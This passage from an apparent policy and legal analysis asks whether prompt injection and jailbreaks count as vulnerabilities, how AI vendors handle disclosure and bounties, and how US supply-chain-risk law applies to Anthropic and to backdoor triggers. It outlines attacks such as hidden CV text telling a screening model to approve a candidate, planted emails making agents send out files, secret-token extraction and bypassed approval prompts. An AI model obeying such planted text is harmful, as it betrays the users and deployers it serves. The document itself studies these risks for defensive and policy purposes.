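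An attacker can misuse a model's authority without obtaining any secrets. In one of David C's examples, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This damages the integrity of the recruiter's decision. David C recommends judging how bad such an attack could be by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

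Some security specialists doubt that a weakness nobody can fix should be called a "vulnerability". Miessler (2025) describes this position and argues against it in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, a reply to a blog post by Joseph Thacker. In the view Miessler rejects, prompt injection is only a delivery mechanism, like a hose carrying poisoned water into a garden. The poison is the attack, and the vulnerability is the plants' susceptibility to poison. A planted email would similarly be a way of reaching some other flaw, such as an agent's freedom to send files to anyone.

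Miessler answers with the example of the Pope, whose job requires him to walk among crowds. Being close to thousands of strangers is still a vulnerability, and calling it one encourages people to look for alternatives, such as a body double. Miessler adds that everybody accepts SQL injection as a vulnerability, and that for consistency they should accept persuadability as one too, since both have the same cause.

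The comparison with SQL injection is valid for this purpose. David C's objection to it concerns the repair, and the CVE Program tells its members to assign numbers "whether or not a Fix is available". David C also calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability, though he says organisations have to manage its risk rather than fix it. A weakness that can't be fixed can therefore still be a vulnerability under the CVE rules.

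The example of the Pope is weaker as a guide to legal wording, because if anything that adds to overall risk is a vulnerability, then having employees and connecting to the internet are vulnerabilities too. Miessler concedes that companies paying for vulnerability reports need to see a specific attack and its impact, because researchers have been sending them bare demonstrations of prompt injection. In practice, the two sides may agree on most reports, since both would want to know what the model did after obeying the planted text.

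OWASP, a software security organisation, again put prompt injection first in its 2026 list for applications built on language models, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The ranking shows that security practitioners take the problem seriously, but it covers risks, a looser category than vulnerabilities.

### The model or the system that trusts it

David C describes prompt injection as developers combining their own instructions with untrusted text, then treating the model's response as if a robust boundary had separated the two. On this account, the model is a component with a known limitation, and the vulnerability is in the system that relies too heavily on the model.

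The catalogue entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, where LLM stands for large language model. It similarly describes a weakness in products that build prompts from outside data. The fault lies in "the way these prompts are constructed", which leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's directions. The entry sits under command injection, the broader family of weaknesses in which outside input alters a command.

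The January 2026 version of the entry gives the example of an app that takes the catalogue numbers of two weaknesses and has a chatbot explain the difference between them. An attacker types a number followed by an order to write a pirate poem, and the chatbot writes the poem. The developer can fix this completely by accepting only text in the form of a catalogue number. This is an ordinary software fix, and it leaves the model as persuadable as before.

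Few assistants can restrict their input so tightly. The entry rates "proper sanitization" of input as a highly effective remedy in general, which is hard to reconcile with David C's warning that attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways. A second, less reassuring example is a joke-telling agent that has a secret token in its instructions and reveals it when a user asks. The first remedy is to add an instruction not to reveal the token, which still depends on a persuadable model following instructions. The second, more reliable remedy is to keep the token out of the instructions.

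CWE-1427 covers only part of persuadability. According to its notes, jailbreaking and attacks through third-party text that the product shouldn't have trusted may come from a different underlying weakness. The entry therefore doesn't clearly cover the criminal-help case, and possibly not the hijacked agent either. It does list poor training as a way the weakness can be introduced, so it doesn't treat the app as the only source. Under the entry, the consequences depend entirely on the surrounding system, so the same weakness might produce a racial slur in one product and let an attacker run programs in another.

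The CVE Program has a rule for products that are vulnerable because they use another product. If there is a secure way to use that other product, each application that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE number. If there is no secure way, a single number covers them all. The deployer of the hijacked agent could have blocked it from sending files to strangers, so the number belongs to the deployer's application. For an assistant that has to read strangers' messages and act on them freely, there may be no secure way to use the model. The model, or perhaps every current model together, would then get a single number, and customers would learn almost nothing from it about which product to avoid.

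Recent vulnerability records attribute the fault to the application even when the choice of model matters. In November 2026 Amazon published a vulnerability in Kiro Web, a programming service. According to the record in CIRCL's database, crafted text could run commands in a customer's development environment if the agent repeated it back to the user. This affected agents running certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, but the record lists only Kiro Web as the affected product, and Amazon fixed the problem itself. Another Amazon record, in the GCVE database, concerns a tool for building agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the step where a human must approve running code, and the remedy was an update to the tool.

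CIRCL listed 32 CVE records under CWE-1427 in early December 2026. One describes an ordinary flaw in an IBM operating system and looks mislabelled, so the total is only a rough guide to how many prompt-injection vulnerabilities have received CVE numbers.

A CVE number doesn't prove that an issue met the definition. Under the CVE rules, an organisation that can't decide whether an issue meets it after a reasonable effort should assign a number anyway, so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus about such issues develops, the programme has to consider changing its rules. The definition may therefore come to include more kinds of persuasion, and what vendors choose to report will influence whether that happens.

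## Which reports of persuadability vendors accept and publish

Most CVE records begin when somebody finds a weakness, tells the vendor privately and waits for a fix before going public. Security specialists developed this practice, called coordinated disclosure, for ordinary software, and AI vendors have had to decide how much of it to extend to models. Their decisions affect what buyers and courts will find when they look up a product's known weaknesses.

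### From private report to public record

OpenAI's CVE assignment policy, published in November 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), follows a typical sequence. A researcher reports a fault privately, and OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within three business days. Its security staff then investigate whether the fault is real and how serious it is. If they confirm it, they often reserve a CVE number, which stays private while engineers work on a fix. The researcher also keeps the fault private during this time. Once a fix or "sufficient mitigation" is in place, OpenAI and the researcher agree on a disclosure date, and OpenAI publishes the record and credits the researcher on request.

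Many vendors also pay for valid reports through bug bounty programs. These practices are largely voluntary, although the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes some reporting compulsory, as a later section explains.

The procedure works best for faults that staff can reproduce, that belong to a particular version of a product, and that engineers can patch. The clinic app's missing access check meets all three conditions, but persuadability often fails at least one.

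The most immediate problem is reproducing the reported behaviour. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) covers more than 140 reports about Google's generative AI products. About one in six led the product team to change something, similar to the rate for Google's bounties as a whole. But staff sometimes couldn't reproduce the behaviour even from a well-written report with a video. They couldn't tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the behaviour occurred only about once in a hundred attempts, in which case even 100 tries may not produce it.

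The affected version is also hard to identify. Brown and Jaycox note that closely related models can respond differently to the same text, and that a problem may disappear and return as Google adjusts a model's training. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI faults, points out that Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and that people reach it through Anthropic's own website or through other companies' products. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. When the same text works against several developers' models, though, no single vendor can deal with the whole problem.

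Patching is no simpler, because retraining and filters usually only lower the attack success rate. Brown and Jaycox write that a model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks. This also complicates a bounty that pays only the first person to report each bug, since two differently worded jailbreaks could count as one bug or two.

The hijacked agent fits the procedure better than the case where a model helps with a crime. If the planted email works often enough, the vendor can reproduce the attack, identify the affected agent and stop it from sending files to strangers.

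### A third of vendors have no reporting channel

Piao and colleagues carried out the largest study of vendors' disclosure policies. They took 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for each company's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies (36%). Another 40% ran bounty programs, and the rest accepted reports without paying or gave little more than a contact address.

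Only 48 companies, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies. The researchers counted how often those policies declared each type of weakness in or out of scope:

| Type of weakness | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
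| Hallucination (confident invention) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 71% for prompt injection is therefore 10 of 14 mentions, and the 27% for jailbreaking is 3 of 11. Of all 264 vendors, about 4% expressly accepted reports of prompt injection, and about 1% expressly accepted reports of jailbreaks.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors, many of them model developers, explain how to report AI weaknesses, though eight of them offer only a separate channel with no reward. The 115 "silent" vendors accept reports about their products but have written nothing about AI. Of the 103 "restrictive" vendors, only seven explicitly refuse AI reports, and the other 96 have no reporting channel. The "restrictive" label can therefore mislead, since a young company that hasn't set up a security inbox may have no view about prompt injection.

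Vendors without an AI-specific policy may still act on reports. The programming tool Cursor had no such policy, yet its maker patched a flaw that let attackers use prompt injection to run any code they chose. The researchers couldn't examine private bounty programmes, and their sample favours companies prominent enough for Gartner to list. Their data end in August 2025, and they list OpenAI among the vendors that offered only a separate, unpaid reporting channel, which is no longer accurate.

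### What four large vendors accept

OpenAI's CVE policy covers technical faults that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, its data or the software it distributes. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses", which it lists under the heading "AI model safety vulnerabilities". OpenAI uses that heading only to send such reports elsewhere, but a lawyer could quote it as an admission that a jailbreak is a vulnerability.

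OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to faults in software it distributes, but not to faults on its own servers. If a planted email hijacked a ChatGPT agent and OpenAI fixed the problem on its servers, there would usually be no CVE record. This policy makes some practical sense, because customers would have nothing to install. Amazon, however, published a record for the fault in its Kiro Web service even though it made the repair itself. A buyer who compares vendors by counting their CVE records may therefore penalise the more open one.

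Since March, OpenAI (2026) has offered a separate safety bounty for problems that may fall short of a security vulnerability. It accepts third-party prompt injections that make an agent leak a user's sensitive information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. This threshold helps the staff who reproduce attacks, but it is a poor guide to danger. An email that hijacks one agent in ten would not qualify, but a criminal who sent it to 1,000 users could expect to reach about 100 people's files.

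Microsoft rates prompt injections by their effect on security. An injection that lets an attacker extract another user's data is "critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and "important" if the victim has to click on something. Microsoft handles harmful content separately, and its staff decide only whether a report is in scope for investigation, not how severe it is. The content categories include self-harm and material that makes crime substantially easier, so Microsoft may investigate both chatbot cases, but it would rate only the hijacked agent on its scale for security faults.

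Microsoft also doesn't treat extracting a service's system prompt as a vulnerability, but VulnCheck assigned a CVE number to a chat assistant in REMS for revealing such a prompt. Vendors can therefore disagree even about what counts as confidential.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features" and need protections that limit misuse at scale. In October 2025 Google moved AI reports from the abuse programme to a separate one. According to the German news site heise, Google accepts prompt injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* was therefore too sweeping in reporting that prompt injections were outside the new programme. The highest basic reward, $20,000,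 is for attacks that alter an account or its data in Google's main products.

Google still wants reports of jailbreaks, but through the feedback buttons in its products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Brown and Jaycox acknowledge that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects", but say one reason for this policy is that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. This is reasonable for minor results such as a rude poem, but in the criminal-help case the victim is outside the session, and in the self-harm case the user is the one who gets hurt.

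Anthropic's public bounty rules, issued in May 2026, cover only infrastructure and code. They exclude jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks researchers to email to a separate address. Ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming agent, are in scope. But if a user has turned on automatic approval of edits and other software then runs a file the agent changed, Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility.

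### Private bounties for jailbreaks

Both OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks in private. OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak (one that works across many forbidden requests) that defeats its safeguards on biological threats. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a similar jailbreak. OpenAI's base reward for an exceptional security fault in its products is higher, at up to $100,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

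Given these sums, vendors probably don't exclude jailbreaks out of indifference. The private programmes are narrow, however, and do nothing for a researcher who finds that a chatbot has explained how to commit a burglary or encouraged a suicidal user.

Participants in both programmes must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already resolved, unless it gives permission to disclose them. But in its ordinary security programme, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Google's motto, as Brown and Jaycox give it, is "we buy bugs, not silence". A buyer can learn that a private jailbreak bounty exists, but not how many people have collected it.

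### What a published fix changed

Amazon's Kiro Web record describes a prompt injection in which crafted text could run commands if the agent repeated it to the user. To fix this, Amazon only had to stop repeated text from running as a command. It didn't need to make the models harder to fool, and nothing in the record suggests that it did.

Amazon likewise updated its agent-building tool to deal with the bypassed approval step. Anthropic is working on a broader fix of the same kind for Claude Code's permission prompt, and warns researchers that it may treat new reports as duplicates until the fix is finished.

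So a vendor can honestly mark a prompt-injection record as fixed after repairing the code around the model, even if the model remains as persuadable as before. A customer is entitled to rely on the fix against the attack in the record, but would be unwise to assume that the model itself is less persuadable. When a jailbreak produces only harmful text, there may be no surrounding code to repair, which helps explain why vendors are reluctant to put jailbreaks through the same procedure.

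### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In June 2026 the US government acted on a reported jailbreak before anyone had agreed on how serious it was. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), officials heard within days of Claude Fable 5's release that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from everyone. Anthropic described the problem as a potential narrow jailbreak supported only by "verbal evidence", while the administration called its source a "highly credible trusted partner".

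After the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and opened a channel for reporting any found in Fable 5. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the scale with CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software vulnerabilities. On Anthropic's scale, scorers add up points for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4.

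One sharp difference between the scale and ordinary disclosure is that the score depends on what else is available to attackers. Anthropic gives the example of a model that someone jailbreaks into finding Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner can find Log4Shell. A missing access check, by contrast, exposes a clinic's records whatever tools other people have.

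Scorers may also raise the level if a jailbreak has no near-term remedy. Several vendors cite the difficulty of fixing jailbreaks as a reason to exclude them from bounties, whereas on this scale that difficulty can make a jailbreak more serious. The scale's approach seems better for buyers, who need to know about lasting weaknesses at least as much as temporary ones. However, the scale is still an early draft and covers only cyberattacks, so it doesn't help with self-harm.

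### One form for every kind of flaw

Longpre and colleagues would replace the vendors' separate categories with a broader one. They define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition resembles the CVE and ISO/IEC definitions of a vulnerability but is not limited to security, and all five test cases meet it.

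The researchers compared 12 reporting systems. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, and a form run by MITRE, the non-profit that manages the CVE Program, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The researchers found little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might share the weakness.

Their alternative, FLARE-AI, is a single form with six required fields. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These answers determine the later questions, and the reporter can then send the completed report to several developers, coordinators and public databases at once. Someone reporting the self-harm case could state that the flaw had caused harm and leave open whether it was a security problem.

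This voluntary system would do more to settle where to send a report than what happens next. Experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, contributed to the design (49 people in all), but Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. A broad definition also brings in more trivial complaints that someone has to sort.

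### Legal protection for researchers

A person who tests a vendor's service without permission may break its terms of use, and in some cases the law. Vendors' policies therefore often include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. Policies that mentioned AI were more detailed in most respects, so the mention of AI may not itself explain the gap.

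Anthropic promises not to pursue researchers who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to find and disclose vulnerabilities in accordance with its policy. It puts jailbreaks outside the policy's scope but invites people to report them by email, so it is unclear whether the promise protects someone who jailbreaks Claude and reports it this way. Members of its private bounty program have clearer permission to attack the model but give up the freedom to publish.

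A company's promise also can't bind a prosecutor. This matters most for child sexual abuse material, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. FLARE-AI directs reports of such material to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting them, and Longpre and colleagues found that few existing systems gave any guidance on the subject.

### Whether to publish a weakness nobody can fix

Coordinated disclosure delays publication until customers can protect themselves. If a fix never comes, publication may only give attackers a working method. Anthropic's scale reflects this concern. It gives the maximum availability score to a jailbreak that is already public and zero to one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, so publishing the method can make the same jailbreak more severe.

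Secrecy also has limits. CNAS reports that in April 2026 Britain's AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The testers were experts, but probably not the only people who could find one, and Longpre and colleagues note that many jailbreaks appear on social media. Waiting for a complete fix could also delay disclosure forever. OpenAI's policy avoids this in principle by allowing disclosure after "sufficient mitigation", but OpenAI has a large say in what is sufficient.

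The case for publishing a report about the hijacked agent is strong. A deployer who knows that planted emails can make an agent send files can withdraw its permission to send them the same day, even if the model never improves. The notice needs to include the product's name, what the attacker achieved, how often the attack worked and how to limit the damage, but it can leave out the text of the email.

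The objection is stronger in the criminal-help case. Customers can do little about a chatbot's answers except stop using it, and the jailbreak's exact wording is most useful to people who want the forbidden help. That justifies withholding the wording, but not hiding the jailbreak's existence or severity from a government agency or a company deciding whether to buy the model.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process for such cases. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it against other developers' models, assess its severity and authorise publication in a way that limits the risk. This would give vendors and officials the same facts, which they lacked in June. It would also let the government control when the public hears about a weakness, and CNAS doesn't explain what a researcher could do if the agencies refused to authorise publication.

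The CVE Program, as it now runs, would struggle to handle reports of persuadability. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that AI tools had flooded it with reports about ordinary software. GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers since January, and Katie Noble, a member of the programme's board, doubted that it could keep up. The programme has temporarily allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to assign numbers to faults that their models find in certain software, but not to the persuadability of the models themselves. If every new wording of a jailbreak needed its own number, there would be no end to the numbers required. A record for each affected product and each kind of harm, updated as the attack success rate changed, would be more manageable and more useful to buyers.

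## Supply-chain risk: the procurement category built for backdoors

A CVE record identifies a weakness in a product, but American procurement law also lets officials act against the supplier. If they decide that using a company's products creates a "supply chain risk," they can exclude the company from government work. Congress created this power with hidden functions in mind, which are much like the planted trigger. In 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, used it against Anthropic, and the resulting lawsuits depended partly on whether a supplier has to intend harm.

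### From foreign routers to a power of exclusion

A government that buys a router can't inspect every chip and line of code in it. The maker, or someone who handles the router on its way from the factory, could add a function that copies traffic to a foreign intelligence service or shuts the network down during a war. Tests may miss it, because a well-made backdoor does nothing until somebody uses it. Often the buyer's only real protection is to decide beforehand whom to trust.

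Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, for example, bars federal agencies from buying telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and generally from contracting with firms that rely on it. These bans apply whether or not anyone has shown that a particular router contains a backdoor.

Two other statutes let officials choose the company themselves. The older one, title 10, section 3252 of the U.S. Code, dates from 2010 and applies to the Department of Defense. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), quotes a Senate report from that year, which blamed "the globalization of the information technology industry" for exposing the department to attack. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence,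 terrorists, or other hostile elements". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a similar power for federal agencies more widely, in title 41, section 4713. *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls the 2018 Act "rarely used".

Under Section 3252, the secretary can exclude a company from supplying national security systems, such as those that run weapons or handle intelligence, whether it sells to the department directly or through a contractor. The 2018 Act allows similar exclusions for a broader range of information technology. Neither power lets officials order repairs. Under both statutes, the official in charge must first find in writing that national security requires the exclusion because of the supply-chain risk, and that no less intrusive step would reasonably do. The 2018 Act also requires that the supplier get notice and a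 chance to respond before it is excluded, unless the matter is urgent.

The commercial damage from a Section 3252 designation can go well beyond the legal exclusion. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the court that such a designation left contractors free to use Claude for other customers, and even as a general tool for writing software that would end up in a national security system. But Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers are advising contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. The Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises Anthropic's own evidence that cancellations could total hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

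### Two definitions of one phrase

The statutes define "supply chain risk" in similar but not identical words.

| Part of the definition | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
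| What they may do it to | design, integrity, manufacturing, production, distribution, installation, operation, maintenance | the same eight, plus disposition and retirement |
| Which products | national security systems | covered information technology |
| With what effect | to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it |

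Both definitions concern the risk that somebody "may" act, so a weakness alone isn't enough, but an agency doesn't have to wait for the sabotage to happen.

"Maliciously introduce unwanted function" is a fair description of a backdoor, and it distinguishes a backdoor by intent. An engineer who forgets to delete a test account and a spy who adds one may leave identical code. To tell them apart, an investigator has to ask whether anyone concealed the account, who knew the password and who stood to gain.

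Ordinary persuadability fails this test because it is a side effect that nobody adds for later use. A developer that knows its model is easy to fool and sells it anyway may be careless, but it hasn't introduced a hidden function. However, a supplier could deliberately leave out training against one kind of attack so that it can use that attack on its customers. That would be a backdoor, but a buyer couldn't tell it from poor engineering by looking at the attack success rate. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, for example, showed that DeepSeek's were weaker but didn't show that anyone had made them so deliberately.

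The general verbs at the end of each list, "otherwise subvert" and "otherwise manipulate", are less clear about whether intent is required. Anthropic's two cases were largely about how broadly those verbs apply.

### What the department feared from Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department then demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions, and on 3 March 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth relied on both statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge two designations in two courts, as its appeal brief explained (Anthropic, 2026).

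The department's case rested mainly on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He meant manipulation by Anthropic, which might disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, though the phrase sounds like a complaint about persuadability. Eric Hamilton, a lawyer for the government, made the same argument at a hearing. He said that Anthropic might object to something the department was doing and "manipulate the software" so that it stopped working as expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

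### The San Francisco judgment

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, set aside the Section 3252 designation. She read the definition as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued about them for months, and insisting on a contract term, however stubbornly, didn't make it a potential adversary of the United States.

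The technical evidence also favoured Anthropic. Neither side disputed that the company couldn't change a model or shut it down once the department had installed it. Each new version had to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers tested it first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining concern was distrust of the company itself, and the district court found no articulable reason to expect sabotage.

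The definition was one of several grounds for the ruling. Lin also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and denied it due process, and found no sign in the record that anyone had considered less intrusive measures.

Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government's side in the other case, thinks the judgment undervalues what a military buyer needs. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he points to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the vendor of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for an army to choose another vendor, which Lin accepted the department was free to do, but it doesn't show that the vendor is a saboteur.

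### "Manipulate" without a bad motive

The challenge under the 2018 Act went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which has exclusive power to review such exclusions. The court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Anthropic had argued that Congress meant the definition for hostile states and other bad actors. The majority instead took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Under these definitions, Anthropic controls how the product works because it trains Claude to decline certain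 tasks, and Claude denies the government a function when it declines a task. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

Anthropic also said that it had no backdoor or kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority added that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin's order describes one such incident, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency was dissatisfied.

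The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion under Section 3252, whose definition is narrower. The rulings conflict more sharply over the government's motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the appeals court found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should be read in light of the neighbouring terms, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Otherwise, any contractor able to enforce a restriction the department dislikes would be a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's terms or face the same label.

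The wording partly supports both sides. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one verb, which suggests that the others don't require malice, and somebody can "extract data" for many reasons. But if manipulating means any skilful control, "sabotage" adds almost nothing to the list. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat. Henderson's reading seems better because it gives each verb a distinct role and fits the fear that led to the category. However, "any person" is broad, and courts usually defer to the executive on national security.

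On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. In the meantime, the majority's reading of the 2018 Act applies.

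### A dispute about control

Neither case was about persuadability. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority: "The nub of this dispute was contractual." The department complained that Claude might refuse and that Anthropic would decide when, not that strangers could talk Claude into things.

That fault is nearly the opposite of persuadability. If Anthropic trains Claude to resist persuasion, a government user will also find it harder to get around Anthropic's restrictions. On the majority's reading, such training may count as manipulation, because it controls what the product will do and denies the buyer some functions. The same change could therefore reduce a vulnerability and add to the developer's supply-chain risk.

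### The statutes applied to a planted trigger

Neither court considered a secret phrase or a planted email, so applying the definitions to them is inference from the wording.

The planted trigger easily fits this category. A phrase that switches the safeguards off is a function the deployer doesn't want, and a supplier who hides it for later use has introduced it maliciously. The trigger compromises the model's design and integrity, and using it would disrupt the way the model is supposed to work. Lin's reading covers it as well as Katsas's does, because the supplier acted covertly.

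Section 3252 applies only if the model is part of a national security system, or a component whose failure could endanger one, and the person who planted the phrase is an adversary. A supplier working for a hostile state qualifies as an adversary. A domestic reseller who plants the phrase to make money may not, although secretly sabotaging a defence system is probably hostile enough. The 2018 Act avoids this question because it refers to "any person", which plainly includes a reseller.

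Evidence would be the main difficulty. An agency doesn't have to find the phrase, but under Lin's approach it would need some concrete reason to suspect the supplier. Signs of tampering, or of a foreign government's influence over the supplier, might be enough. Lin pointed out that many software vendors could add unwanted functions undetected, and treated this as a reason not to single one out.

Excluding the supplier is a sensible remedy in this case. Even if engineers find one trigger and remove it, the agency can't be sure that the supplier hasn't hidden another.

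### A model that any outsider can steer

Suppose that, in the hijacked-agent case, a foreign intelligence service plants the email and the agent works on a defence network. Most of Section 3252, read literally, fits this case, because an adversary has subverted the operation of a national security system to spy on it. The 2018 Act fits even more closely, since "any person" includes an ordinary thief and "extract data" describes the theft. Katsas defines manipulation as skilful control, which describes a successful prompt injection well.

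An agency could therefore argue that a model any outsider can steer is open to manipulation within the meaning of the Act. A victory for Anthropic on rehearing wouldn't necessarily defeat this argument. Henderson's narrower reading requires subversion and deception, and someone who plants an email to steer the model engages in both. The dispute over motive matters when a supplier openly restricts its own product, but makes little difference when a spy manipulates the model.

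The argument covers too many cases unless something narrows the definition. The clinic app's missing access check also lets anyone extract data, as do many serious flaws in operating systems, yet nobody would call every maker of flawed software a supply-chain risk. Even an employee who asks a model for a shorter summary is skilfully controlling its operation in the dictionary sense.

The phrase "supply chain" is the most likely limit on what the Act covers. A supply chain consists of the people who design, make, distribute and maintain a product. The Act's main remedy, barring a particular supplier, makes sense if the danger comes from one of these people or from someone who can reach the product through them. A stranger who sends an email to the finished product is not part of the chain. On this view, the Act targets untrustworthy sources and leaves weaknesses in the product to other rules.

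An agency would have two answers. The list of things a person may manipulate includes "operation", which happens after delivery, and the 2010 Senate report on the older statute referred to "other defects introduced by suppliers". Neither is very persuasive, because a supplier can also interfere with operation, for example through a service it runs, and the report mentioned those defects alongside counterfeit and malicious code.

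Exclusion must also be necessary to reduce the risk, which is hard to establish because every general model seems to be persuadable to some degree, as Gray Swan's competition suggested. Replacing one model with another that is about as persuadable does little to reduce an agency's exposure. The government's concession about "black box" models hurt its case in San Francisco for a similar reason.

The Washington judges may be less troubled by this. At the May hearing, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports, Katsas and Rao raised the concern that Claude is opaque, although other models are too. "The model is unpredictable," Katsas said. (A judge's remark at a hearing isn't a ruling, and the case was still about Anthropic's control.)

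The argument that every model is persuadable is also weaker when models differ widely in how persuadable they are. According to CAISI's 2025 figures, replacing DeepSeek's model with an American one would have cut the risk of hijacking considerably. But those figures are evidence of a weak product, so an agency that wanted to exclude DeepSeek as a dangerous source would do better to rely on who controls the company.

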